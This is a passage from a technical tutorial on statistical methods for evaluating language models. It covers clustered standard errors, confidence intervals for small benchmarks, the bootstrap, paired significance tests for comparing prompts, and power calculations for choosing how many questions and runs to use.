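The formulas so far assume that each question is drawn independently from the population, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM contains each of its 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong, so ten questions on one passage provide less information than ten questions on ten different passages.

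Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. The calculation starts from the square of the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1 / n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

If the model tends to do well on all the questions about one passage and badly on all those about another, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If results within a passage are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error hardly changes. Miller applied both calculations to real results from Anthropic's models:

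| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give a score about as precise as 1,000 unrelated questions would. MGSM's 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 700 unrelated ones. RACE-H loses little precision, partly because it has only three or four questions per passage.

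According to a rule from survey research, clustering multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. Suppose prompt A's 200 questions came from 40 passages with five questions each, and ρ was 0.3. The multiplier would be √2.2, or about 1.5, so the standard error would rise from 3.1 to 4.6 points and the interval would run from roughly 61% to 79%.

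Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a more extreme case on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of a school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small Qwen model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions each. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the model's score on the full pool only 51% of the time. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so increasing the number of versions per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

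Clustered methods also need a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu tried intervals based on resampling whole templates, which allow for clustering in much the same way as clustered standard errors. With ten templates, these intervals covered the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the equivalent intervals covered it 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two projects, and never when all 40 came from one, because a single project gives no evidence of how much scores differ between projects. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval by the survey formula, which raised coverage to 93% for the ten templates. The estimate has to suit the model as well as the benchmark, because ρ varied widely between systems tested on SWE-bench.

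### Small benchmarks

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this normal approximation is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions. Many benchmarks are that small because experts have to write or label the questions. One set of 510 annotated legal contracts, for example, cost an estimated $2 million.

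Bowyer and colleagues tested the approximation in simulations where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each benchmark size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then measured each interval type's coverage, which is how often it contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal-approximation interval's coverage was 92.5% instead of 95%, and it did worse on smaller benchmarks.

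With a coverage of 92.5%, the interval misses the true accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, which is a moderate error. However, this coverage is an average over all accuracies, and the approximation is worst near 0% and 100%. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, coverage on 100 questions is only about 88%, by a binomial calculation. The problem therefore matters most for strong models on small benchmarks.

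If a model gets 28 of 30 questions right in a single run, its score is 93.3%. The simple formula gives a standard error of 4.6 points and an interval from 84.4% to 102.3%, which includes impossible values. On 30 questions, the upper limit exceeds 100% whenever the model makes one, two or three mistakes. If it makes none, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though 30 correct answers don't prove that the model never fails.

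The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems. The normal approximation computes the standard error from the observed accuracy. Wilson's method instead goes through every possible true accuracy and keeps those that would make the observed result unsurprising. If the true accuracy were 80%, the standard error would be 7.3 points and the observed 93.3% would lie 1.8 standard errors above it, so 80% stays in the interval. If the true accuracy were 75%, the observed score would lie 2.3 standard errors above it, so 75% drops out. With p for the observed accuracy and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

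[ p + z²/(2n) ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 28 out of 30, this gives 78.7% to 98.2%. For 30 out of 30, it gives 88.6% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. This method starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible true accuracy was before the test, and updates it with the results. If all accuracies were equally plausible at the start, 28 right answers and 2 wrong ones give an updated distribution called Beta(29, 3), whose middle 95% runs from 78.6% to 98.0%. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in this range. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

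| Method | 95% interval for 28 out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 84.4% to 102.3% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 83.3% to 100% |
| Wilson | 78.7% to 98.2% |
| Bayesian, all accuracies equally plausible | 78.6% to 98.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 77.9% to 99.2% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval is guaranteed to cover the true accuracy at least 95% of the time if the questions are independent, but it is usually wider than necessary. In practice, the methods differ mostly at the lower end of the interval. Someone who needs a model to be right at least 80% of the time could take the first two intervals as proof that it is, but could not conclude this from the other three.

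The main simulation favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same even distribution that the method assumes. When they instead concentrated the accuracies around high, middling or low values, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on very small benchmarks but generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation. The case for Wilson intervals doesn't depend on that prior, and other work supports it. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that with fewer than 50 cases, normal-approximation intervals often had coverage of around 92.5%, even at accuracies of 50% to 70%, while Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals performed well. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong scores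 on fewer than 100 questions.

The choice between the two interval methods hardly matters on larger benchmarks. For example, Prompt A's fourth run had 141 right answers out of 200, for which the normal approximation gives an interval of 64.2% to 76.8% and the Wilson method gives 63.8% to 76.4%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works with thousands of questions, but argue that researchers cannot easily tell in advance how many are enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use.

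Wilson's formula is for one right-or-wrong result per question. If the model got the same 28 questions right in five runs, pooling the replies into 140 out of 150 would narrow the interval to between 88.2% and 96.3%, even though the four extra runs added no information about other questions. None of the methods in the table accounts for clusters of related questions either. In simulations with such clusters, Bowyer and colleagues found that even 95% intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true value too rarely on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters came close to 95% coverage at every size.

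### What the bootstrap adds

Many evaluation programs compute uncertainty with the bootstrap. For prompt A, the program draws 200 questions at random from the 200 in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the mean score on this set, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the standard deviation of the means as the standard error.

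For a plain average, the bootstrap adds nothing because the formula already gives the standard deviation of the resampled means. It would return 3.1 points again, apart from a small simulation error. Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. It becomes useful for a median or for an F1 score, which combines two kinds of error rate and is not a simple average over questions.

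The bootstrap does not make up for having few questions. If a model gets 28 of 30 questions right, every resampled set is drawn from those same 30 results, and about one set in eight contains no mistakes. The percentile bootstrap interval is the middle 95% of the resampled scores, here 83.3% to 100%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals on small benchmarks contained the true value less often than they should, for both accuracy and F1 scores. Arawjo tested several versions and advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 questions, although one variant, which smooths the data first, contained the true value as often as it should when scores were not simply right or wrong.

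The result also depends on what the program resamples. If it drew from prompt A's 1,000 replies as though they were unrelated, it would reproduce the mistaken standard error of 1.4 points. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) measured how much this matters for AI agents that operate computer programs. Its test suite had several scenarios, several configurations of each scenario and several attempts at each configuration. Resampling only the attempts gave intervals with 17% coverage. Resampling configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and resampling scenarios too raised it to 95%.

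A label such as "bootstrapped" is therefore not enough to interpret an error bar. Arawjo's post quotes Anthropic describing some recent error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". If that means resampling the replies to each problem while keeping the problems fixed, the bars show only run-to-run variance.

### Is a benchmark a sample of anything?

Few benchmarks are random samples, so one could object that prompt A's interval of 64.3% to 76.5% describes an imaginary population. On this view, the honest choice is to report only the run-to-run uncertainty, which doesn't assume such a population.

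The objection is sound for claims about the benchmark's own questions. For broader claims, leaving out question-sampling variance means assuming that the choice of questions made no difference. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for this error, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies his argument to claims about GPT-4 and retells one of his thought experiments. Two experimenters test whether people do a task better with nouns than with verbs, and each picks a different random set of words. Both want to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. If they analyse their data as though their own words were the only ones, a significant result may come from a lucky choice of words, and testing more people on the same words would not fix this.

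The population still has to be specified, because the right width of the interval depends on it. Qiu drew smaller benchmarks from MATH-500, whose problems fall into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When each benchmark took all its problems from 12 of the groups, so that the mix changed from draw to draw, ordinary 95% intervals covered the score on the full pool only 58% of the time. When every benchmark kept the same mix, they covered it 99% of the time, slightly more than intended. Prompt A's interval is a fair guide to another 200 questions chosen in much the same way, but a change of subject or difficulty could easily move the score outside it.

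Some departures from random sampling bias the score, and the standard error does not measure that bias. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists two conditions for inferring performance on unseen data from a benchmark score. The questions must be independent draws from a single distribution, and they must be independent of the model, which rules out questions in its training data. If the benchmark includes such questions, the model's score may be too high even when the confidence interval is narrow.

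How benchmark makers filter questions also affects what a score describes. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) distinguishes filtering by a fixed rule, such as a limit on length, from filtering by models' answers. With a fixed rule, a comparison still describes the questions that satisfy the rule. When makers keep only questions that certain models get wrong, the result also depends on which models they used. This can distort a comparison of prompts. Suppose the makers discarded every question that a model answered correctly under prompt A. The remaining questions would be ones that A tends to miss, so prompt B could score higher on them even if the two prompts were equally good on the original pool.

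## How should two methods be compared on the same questions?

Prompt B's mean of 73.1% has a standard error of about 3.0 points, close to prompt A's 3.1. Both prompts were tested on the same 200 questions, so these two figures alone don't determine the uncertainty of the 2.7-point gain. They would if the prompts had been tested on different questions. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the gap between them changes little. A paired test accounts for this by comparing the prompts on each question before averaging.

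### From two scores to one set of differences

When two estimates are independent, their variances add, so the unpaired standard error of the gain is:

unpaired SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(3.1² + 3.0²) = 4.3 points

The 95% interval then runs from −5.8 to 11.2 points. Miller notes that anyone can do this calculation from published scores and standard errors, even if two groups used different random subsets of the questions.

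The paired calculation needs the results for each question. The researcher averages each prompt's results on question i over the runs and subtracts A's average from B's to get a difference, dᵢ. If B is right in four runs out of five and A in two, dᵢ is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The mean of the 200 differences, d̄, equals the gap between the two overall scores, 2.7 points. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions:

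paired SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30. The paired standard error is then 0.30 / √200, or 2.1 points, half the unpaired figure. The gain is only 1.27 standard errors, so the p-value is about 0.20, and the interval runs from −1.5 to 6.9 points. The data do not establish that B is better on questions of this kind.

Pairing helps because of a general rule about differences:

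variance of (b − a) = variance of a + variance of b − 2 × covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when questions that are easy under one prompt tend to be easy under the other. Random variation in individual replies doesn't add to it, because each prompt's replies are drawn separately. In the example, the question averages have variances of 0.194 for A and 0.182 for B, with a covariance of 0.143 and a correlation of 0.76. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.194 + 0.182 − 2 × 0.143 = 0.090, which gives a standard deviation of 0.30. Without pairing, the researcher would need about four times as many questions for the same precision.

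If a paper reports only the two standard errors and the correlation r between the question scores, readers can still recover the paired figure:

paired SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Miller therefore recommends reporting the correlation alongside the gain, its standard error and its interval. When the two variances are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. Miller's worked example has variances of 1/12 each and a covariance of 1/24, so the reduction is a half, although Miller gives it as a third.

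If the questions come in related groups, the differences within a group may be correlated. To calculate the standard error of d̄ in that case, the researcher multiplies (dᵢ − d̄) by (dⱼ − d̄) for every ordered pair of questions in the same group, including each question with itself, adds up the products across all groups, takes the square root and divides by n.

Treating all 1,000 answers per prompt as independent gives an unpaired standard error of 2.0 points. This is close to the correct 2.1 only by coincidence, because pooling the answers makes the figure too small and ignoring the pairing makes it too large. A researcher who takes paired differences but still treats the 1,000 pairs as independent gets a standard error of 1.1 points and a p-value of about 0.01, which looks significant only because of the pooling.

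### Counting wins and losses in a single run

With one run per prompt, every answer is right or wrong, and four counts describe the whole comparison. In run 1, A got 140 questions right and B got 146:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 131 | 9 |
| A wrong | 15 | 45 |

Only the 24 questions on which the prompts disagree bear on which is better. If the prompts were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test gives the probability that 24 tosses split at least as unevenly as 15 to 9. The chance of nine or fewer heads is 0.154, and doubling it to cover both directions gives a p-value of 0.31. With b and c for the two kinds of disagreement, the formula is:

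p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), for k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

Here C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from b + c, and any result above 1 counts as 1. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, applies this formula to pairs of models that answered the same questions with the same seed. McNemar's original 1947 version compares (b − c)² / (b + c) with a standard distribution. It gives 0.22 here. The exact version is safer when there are few disagreements.

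The totals alone cannot replace these counts. B's lead of six questions could have come from many different splits:

| Only B right | Only A right | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 9 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 34 | 0.56 |

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used McNemar's test to check whether methods for running a model more efficiently make its answers worse. When they stored part of the working memory of Llama 3.1 8B at lower precision, accuracy over 25,282 questions fell by 0.79 percentage points. Only the original model was right on 1,241 questions, and only the lower-precision version was right on 1,042. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.44 points for the drop and a 95% interval that includes zero. The paired standard error is 0.19 points, and the McNemar p-value is 0.000017.

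That p-value is one-sided, so it counts only results in which the cheaper version does worse and is half the two-sided value. A one-sided test is legitimate when researchers decide in advance to look only for harm. A new prompt can help or hurt, so a two-sided test is the better default for comparing prompts.

Disagreements alone are not evidence of a difference. When Kübler and colleagues ran the original model a second time with the same command, 331 answers changed between right and wrong. The changes split almost evenly, with 163 in one direction and 168 in the other, as expected under the null hypothesis.

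*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) ran exact McNemar tests on 200 questions per dataset. It compared only the best configuration with the second best, and only where a single configuration came first. A p-value above 0.05 in this test does not show whether the best configuration beats the simplest prompt, which is often what readers want to know.

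*Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) compares majority voting with a method that corrects errors across sampled reasoning. The two methods disagreed on 92 questions, and the error-correcting method did better on 63 of them (p = 0.0005). Both used the same stored replies, and the paper warns that the p-value does not measure how stable the result would be with new replies. A single run cannot separate run-to-run variance from question-sampling variance, but the test accounts for their total if chance effects are independent across questions.

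### Several answers per question

The McNemar test takes one result per prompt for each question, so adding up the disagreements from all five runs would repeat the pooling mistake. If the model gave identical answers in every run, the 15 and 9 disagreements would become 75 and 45, and the p-value would fall from 0.31 to 0.008. Kübler and colleagues point out this problem and recommend averaging each question's results over the runs, then using a test that accepts fractions.

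The sign-flip permutation test does so in four steps:

1. Compute the difference dᵢ for each question and the mean of the differences.
2. Reverse the sign of each difference with probability one half, and compute the mean again.
3. Repeat step 2 m times, and count the c repetitions whose mean is at least as far from zero as the real one.
4. Report p = (c + 1) / (m + 1).

Reversing a sign swaps the two prompts' results on that question, which should make no difference if the prompts are equivalent. The added 1 counts the observed arrangement and prevents a p-value of zero. In the example, about 2,000 of 10,000 repetitions would have a mean at least as far from zero as 2.7 points, so the p-value is again about 0.20.

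Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, applied this test to prompts. They compared clean prompts with versions containing English learners' grammatical mistakes, and measured how far each model relied on stereotypes. On their bias tests, each model gave ten answers per item, five for each of two orders of the answer options. The researchers combined the ten into one value before swapping, so each item counted once. On WinoBias, which tests whether models match pronouns to occupations by stereotype, the mistakes significantly increased bias at the higher error rates.

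Reducing fractional scores to wins and losses discards information, because a difference of 0.8 then counts the same as a difference of 0.2. Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed Llama model whose average score for overlap with reference answers had dropped from 59.2% to 55.3%. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.00001. Counting which model scored higher on each question gave 0.023, and rounding every score to 0 or 1 gave 0.042.

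The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes some account of how large the differences are. The researcher drops the questions on which the prompts tie, ranks the remaining differences from smallest to largest, ignoring sign, and adds up the ranks of those that favour B. The p-value is the probability that random signs would give a sum at least as far from its expected value as the observed sum. With a single run, all the remaining differences have the same size, so their ranks are equal and the test gives the same result as McNemar's.

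With several runs per question, the Wilcoxon result can contradict the accuracy figures. Suppose prompt B's accuracy is 0.2 higher than A's on each of 30 questions and 1.0 lower on each of six. Both the gains and the losses total 6, so the prompts have the same overall accuracy. But the gains have a rank sum of 465 and the losses 201, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. The p-value is small because B does slightly better on most of the questions.

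All four tests assume that the questions are independent of one another. They differ in the following ways:

| Test | Scores | Null hypothesis | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | any, including averages over runs | the mean difference is zero | enough questions for the mean difference to follow a bell curve |
| Exact McNemar | one right-or-wrong result per prompt | a disagreement is equally likely to favour either prompt | none, even with few disagreements |
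| Sign-flip permutation | any, including averages over runs | swapping the prompts' results on a question makes no difference | none, even with few questions |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | any, including averages over runs | the differences are symmetric around zero | the sizes of differences on different questions are comparable |

For the t-test, the researcher divides the mean difference by the paired standard error and looks up the result in the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom are the number of independent deviations used to compute the standard deviation, 199 in the example. With that many, the t-distribution is very close to the normal distribution.

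The Mann–Whitney test is unpaired, although its other name, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, makes it easy to confuse with the paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It pools the scores of both prompts, ranks them, and checks whether one prompt's scores tend to rank higher. It does not use information about which two scores came from the same question, so shuffling the order of B's results would leave the p-value unchanged. On run 1 it gives a p-value of about 0.5, against 0.31 for the exact McNemar test. Because it does not account for the same questions tending to be hard for both prompts, it will miss many gains that a paired test would find.

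### Testing the run scores instead

Many papers apply a paired t-test to the run totals. In the example, B scores 3.0, 0.5, 5.5, 3.0 and 1.5 points higher than A in the five runs. These differences have a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.89, so the standard error is 1.89 / √5, or 0.85. This gives t = 3.19 with 4 degrees of freedom, and a p-value of about 0.03.

The p-values of 0.03 and 0.20 from the same 2,000 answers do not conflict, because they test different claims. The run-level test (p = 0.03) tests only whether prompt B is better on these 200 questions, since the spread between runs does not include the variance from sampling questions. The question-level test (p = 0.20) tests whether B is better on questions of this kind. A paper therefore cannot use the 0.03 to justify recommending prompt B for general use.

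The run-level test has a further fault. Run 1 of prompt A has no more to do with run 1 of prompt B than with run 4, because the numbers record only the order in which the researcher happened to start the runs. If the researcher sorts both lists before subtracting, the scores pair up like this:

| Prompt A, sorted | 69.0 | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt B, sorted | 72.0 | 72.5 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
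| Difference | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The mean difference is still 2.7 points, but the standard deviation of the differences falls to 0.27, so t is about 22 and the p-value is about 0.000025. The 120 possible ways of matching the runs give p-values from about 0.000025 to 0.035. The scores are the same in every matching, so a test whose result depends on the matching cannot be measuring anything about the prompts.

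The unpaired t-test is the right choice for runs that share nothing. It uses the spread within each prompt's five scores and gives a standard error of 0.61 points, whatever order the scores are in, and a p-value of about 0.002. The Mann–Whitney test is also valid because the runs are not paired. It gives a p-value of 0.008, since all of B's scores exceed all of A's. The evidence for prompt B is therefore strong on these exact questions. Wang likewise treats replies to a question as interchangeable when estimating variances, so any reply under one prompt can be compared with any reply under the other.

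### When a seed makes real pairs

Pairing by run makes sense when the seed fixes something that affects both methods. If seed 1 selects one set of worked examples and both prompts include that set, a lucky selection raises both scores in run 1, and subtracting one score from the other removes part of that shared effect. Sharing a token-sampling seed helps much less, because the model assigns different probabilities to words under different prompts, so the same random numbers soon lead to different words. Users of API-served models often cannot set a seed.

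Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the condition as a formula. For n seeds, where Y₁ and Y₀ are the two systems' results on a seed:

variance of paired estimate = variance of independent estimate − (2/n) × covariance of Y₁ and Y₀

Pairing makes the estimate more precise when the covariance is positive, makes no difference when it is zero, and makes the estimate less precise when it is negative. Sharma tested this on a simulated economy with 100 households, not on a language model. Each seed fixed the starting conditions, random events and course of training for two runs, one with a universal basic income and one without. Over 22 seeds, the payment lowered a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a paired interval of 0.027 to 0.052. Without pairing, the interval ran from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018.

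*Belief-State Engine* (2026) uses the same design for language models that plan with incomplete information. Each seed fixes the hidden starting state and the noise in what the model observes, and every method runs on the same list of seeds. Each of these seeds defines a test problem, so pairing by seed is the same as pairing by question.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, ran a paired test on training runs. They compared ways of training a model to search for evidence, using eight seeds, each of which gave every method the same starting point and data order. On HotpotQA their method beat a close rival under all eight seeds, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. They computed the mean difference under all 256 possible patterns of signs for the eight differences. Only the observed pattern and its exact reverse were as extreme, which gave a p-value of 2/256,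 or 0.008. They define the target of this test as the average gain on a fixed set of questions. To include uncertainty about the questions, they resampled both the seeds and the source documents, which gave an interval of 2.9 to 5.6 points.

Pairing runs by seed is sensible but may not help, because a shared seed does not guarantee that two methods will have good and bad runs together. In their results on MuSiQue, another benchmark that requires several linked facts, the two methods' scores have a correlation of about 0.7 across seeds, and pairing cuts the standard error of the gain from 0.71 to 0.41 points. On HotpotQA the correlation is about −0.5, and pairing raises the standard error from 0.55 to 0.66 points. With only eight seeds, these correlations are rough estimates, and the true value on HotpotQA may well be near zero.

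Models can also serve as the paired units. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compares chain-of-thought with standard prompting using a Wilcoxon test in which each model contributes one difference. The test supported a systematic rise in reasoning scores but not in knowledge scores. This design addresses whether the effect extends across models, which testing one model on more questions cannot establish. The paper combines the thinking and non-thinking modes of Qwen3-8B into one unit because they are not independent evidence. For changes to the questions themselves, it uses McNemar tests across questions, separately for each model.

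### The size of the gain

In the majority-voting comparison with a p-value of 0.0005, the 95% interval for the gain was only 0.14 to 1.15 points. As Wang argues, researchers also need to decide, preferably in advance, how large a gain must be to matter. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* counts a condition as improved only if it beats the comparison condition by at least ten points.

The simplest effect size is the gain in percentage points, reported with its interval. Prompt B gains 2.7 points over prompt A, with an interval from −1.5 to 6.9. When scores are high, the share of errors removed can also be useful. B lowers the error rate from 29.6% to 26.9%, which is about 9% fewer errors than A.

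Standardized effect sizes are easier to misread. Cohen's d for paired data is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. B's gain has a d of 0.027 / 0.30 = 0.09 with questions as units, but 2.7 / 1.89 = 1.4 with runs as units. The run-level d is larger only because a score over 200 questions varies much less than the result on one question. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* reports the rank-biserial correlation with its Wilcoxon tests. This is the sum of ranks in favour of a method minus the sum against, divided by the sum of all ranks, so it is 1 when every unit improves, however slightly.

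Overlapping confidence intervals do not show that two prompts are equally good, though readers often judge a gain by whether the intervals overlap. Prompt A's interval is 64.3% to 76.5% and prompt B's is about 67.2% to 79.0%, so they share more than nine points. Even for independent scores with equal standard errors, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is already significant, but the intervals separate only when the gap reaches 3.9. Pairing widens this discrepancy. In the example, a gain of 4.2 points would be significant and a gain of five points would have a p-value of 0.02, but the intervals would overlap until the gain reached 12 points.

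Two prompts should be compared using the interval for the difference between them. To claim that they are practically equivalent, a researcher has to choose a margin beforehand, such as two points either way, and show that the whole interval lies inside it. The example doesn't support a gain, and because the interval extends almost seven points in prompt B's favour, it doesn't support equivalence either.

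### Which source of variance dominates?

Pairing reduces question-sampling variance, and averaging over runs reduces run-to-run variance. How much each helps depends on which source of variance is larger after pairing. To measure this, Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025, since revised) uses question-level results from many benchmarks and settings to compute the variance of the paired difference for more than 100,000 pairs of models. Where a model answered each question several times, Wang splits that variance into its two sources. MATH500 had about 1,000 replies per question, but SWE-bench Verified had only one, so Wang could estimate only the total variance there.

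Wang illustrates the stakes with HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models with an accuracy of about 50%:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

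Either step alone helps only modestly, because it leaves one large source of variance. Using both makes it possible to detect differences about a quarter the size. Wang notes that Meta's Llama 3 report gave unpaired intervals of about ±7 points for this benchmark, too wide to separate many of the models it compared.

The main finding is that run-to-run variance usually exceeds question-sampling variance in paired comparisons at the commonly used temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On MATH500, the standard error from question sampling was typically less than half the standard error from run-to-run variation. Wang's explanation is that current models with similar overall accuracy tend to do badly on the same questions, so subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes most of the effect of question difficulty. The random variation in individual replies remains because it is independent for each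 model.

Pairing can help a lot when the two systems are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. A paired analysis of single answers put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five successive checkpoints from each run raised it to 3.5.

Wang also found that the total paired variance for single runs is predictable. Suppose two models have the same chance u of answering any given question correctly. Their paired difference on that question then has a variance of 2u(1 − u), all of it from run-to-run variation. If u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across questions, where p is the overall accuracy, this variance averages to p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single model's right-or-wrong score. The standard error of a paired difference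 is therefore roughly that of one model's score. This rule of thumb fitted most of the benchmarks.

The running example is the opposite of Wang's typical case. For a single run, replies contribute 2 × 0.0185 = 0.037 to the variance of each question's difference. Question sampling contributes 0.083, which is the observed 0.090 minus a fifth of 0.037. The model mostly repeats itself, but the two prompts succeed on somewhat different questions. More runs therefore help little:

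| | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2.4 points | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Same example with the two variances swapped | 2.4 points | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |

The figures are paired standard errors on 200 questions. The rule of thumb gives 3.2 points for a single run, which is too high for these two prompts.

Wang's findings may not hold for other kinds of scoring, because all the benchmarks score answers for correctness. The analysis also does not adjust for related questions. The main finding need not hold at low temperatures, as the CRUXEval results show. On multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, models close to guessing also departed from the predicted total, and their variances were nearer those of independent answers. An improvement in average accuracy may also disappear in practice. If one model is right 60% of the time on every question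 and another is right 90% of the time, majority voting over enough replies brings both to 100%.

The study also compares models, and prompts may behave differently. Two wordings of the same instruction on one model might have even more similar success rates on each question than two models do, which would favour extra runs. A direct prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt could succeed on different questions, as in the running example, which would make extra questions more useful. Two runs per prompt are enough to estimate both variances roughly, so a researcher can check which case applies before doing the rest.

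## How many questions and runs are needed to detect a gain?

With rough estimates of both variances, a researcher can calculate in advance how large a gain a study could detect. In the running example, five runs of each prompt on 200 questions have an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true gain is about 5.9 points, more than twice the 2.7 points measured.

### From a standard error to a detectable gain

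A measured gain is significant at the 0.05 level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain were exactly that size, the measured gain would miss the threshold half the time, so power would be 50%. Power reaches 80% when the true gain is another 0.84 standard errors larger, so the smallest gain a study can detect with 80% power, called the minimum detectable effect, is 2.80 standard errors. Wang's thresholds for HumanEval, such as 11 points for an unpaired single run, use 1.96, so a study would miss true differences of that size half the time.

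Miller turns this reasoning into a formula for the number of questions:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- n is the number of independent questions.
- δ is the true gain to detect, written as a fraction (0.03 for three points).
- α is the false-positive rate. At 0.05, z_α/2 is 1.96.
- β is the chance of missing the gain. At 0.20, which means 80% power, z_β is 0.84.
- ω² is the question-sampling variance of the paired difference.
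- σ_A² and σ_B² are the run-to-run variances per question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs.

Because δ is squared, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many questions.

In Miller's first case, there is no run-to-run variance and ω² is 1/9. Detecting a gain of three points then takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.0009, or about 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 comes from the same arithmetic slip as in the earlier paired example. The stated assumptions give 1/12, which would require 727 questions.

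In the second case, Miller fixes the benchmark at 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, and solves for the detectable difference, δ. Each model has a run-to-run variance of 1/6. Increasing the number of runs from one to ten reduces δ from 13.2 to 7.5 points (13.3 and 7.6 with exact rounding). With ω² corrected to 1/12, the figures are 12.9 and 6.8.

For prompts A and B, ω² is 0.083 and each run-to-run variance is 0.0185:

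| Runs per prompt | Standard error on 200 questions | Detectable gain on 200 questions | Questions needed to detect 2.7 points | Replies per prompt at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 points | 6.9 points | 1,290 | 1,290 |
| 5 | 2.1 points | 5.9 points | 970 | 4,850 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 points | 5.7 points | 890 | – |

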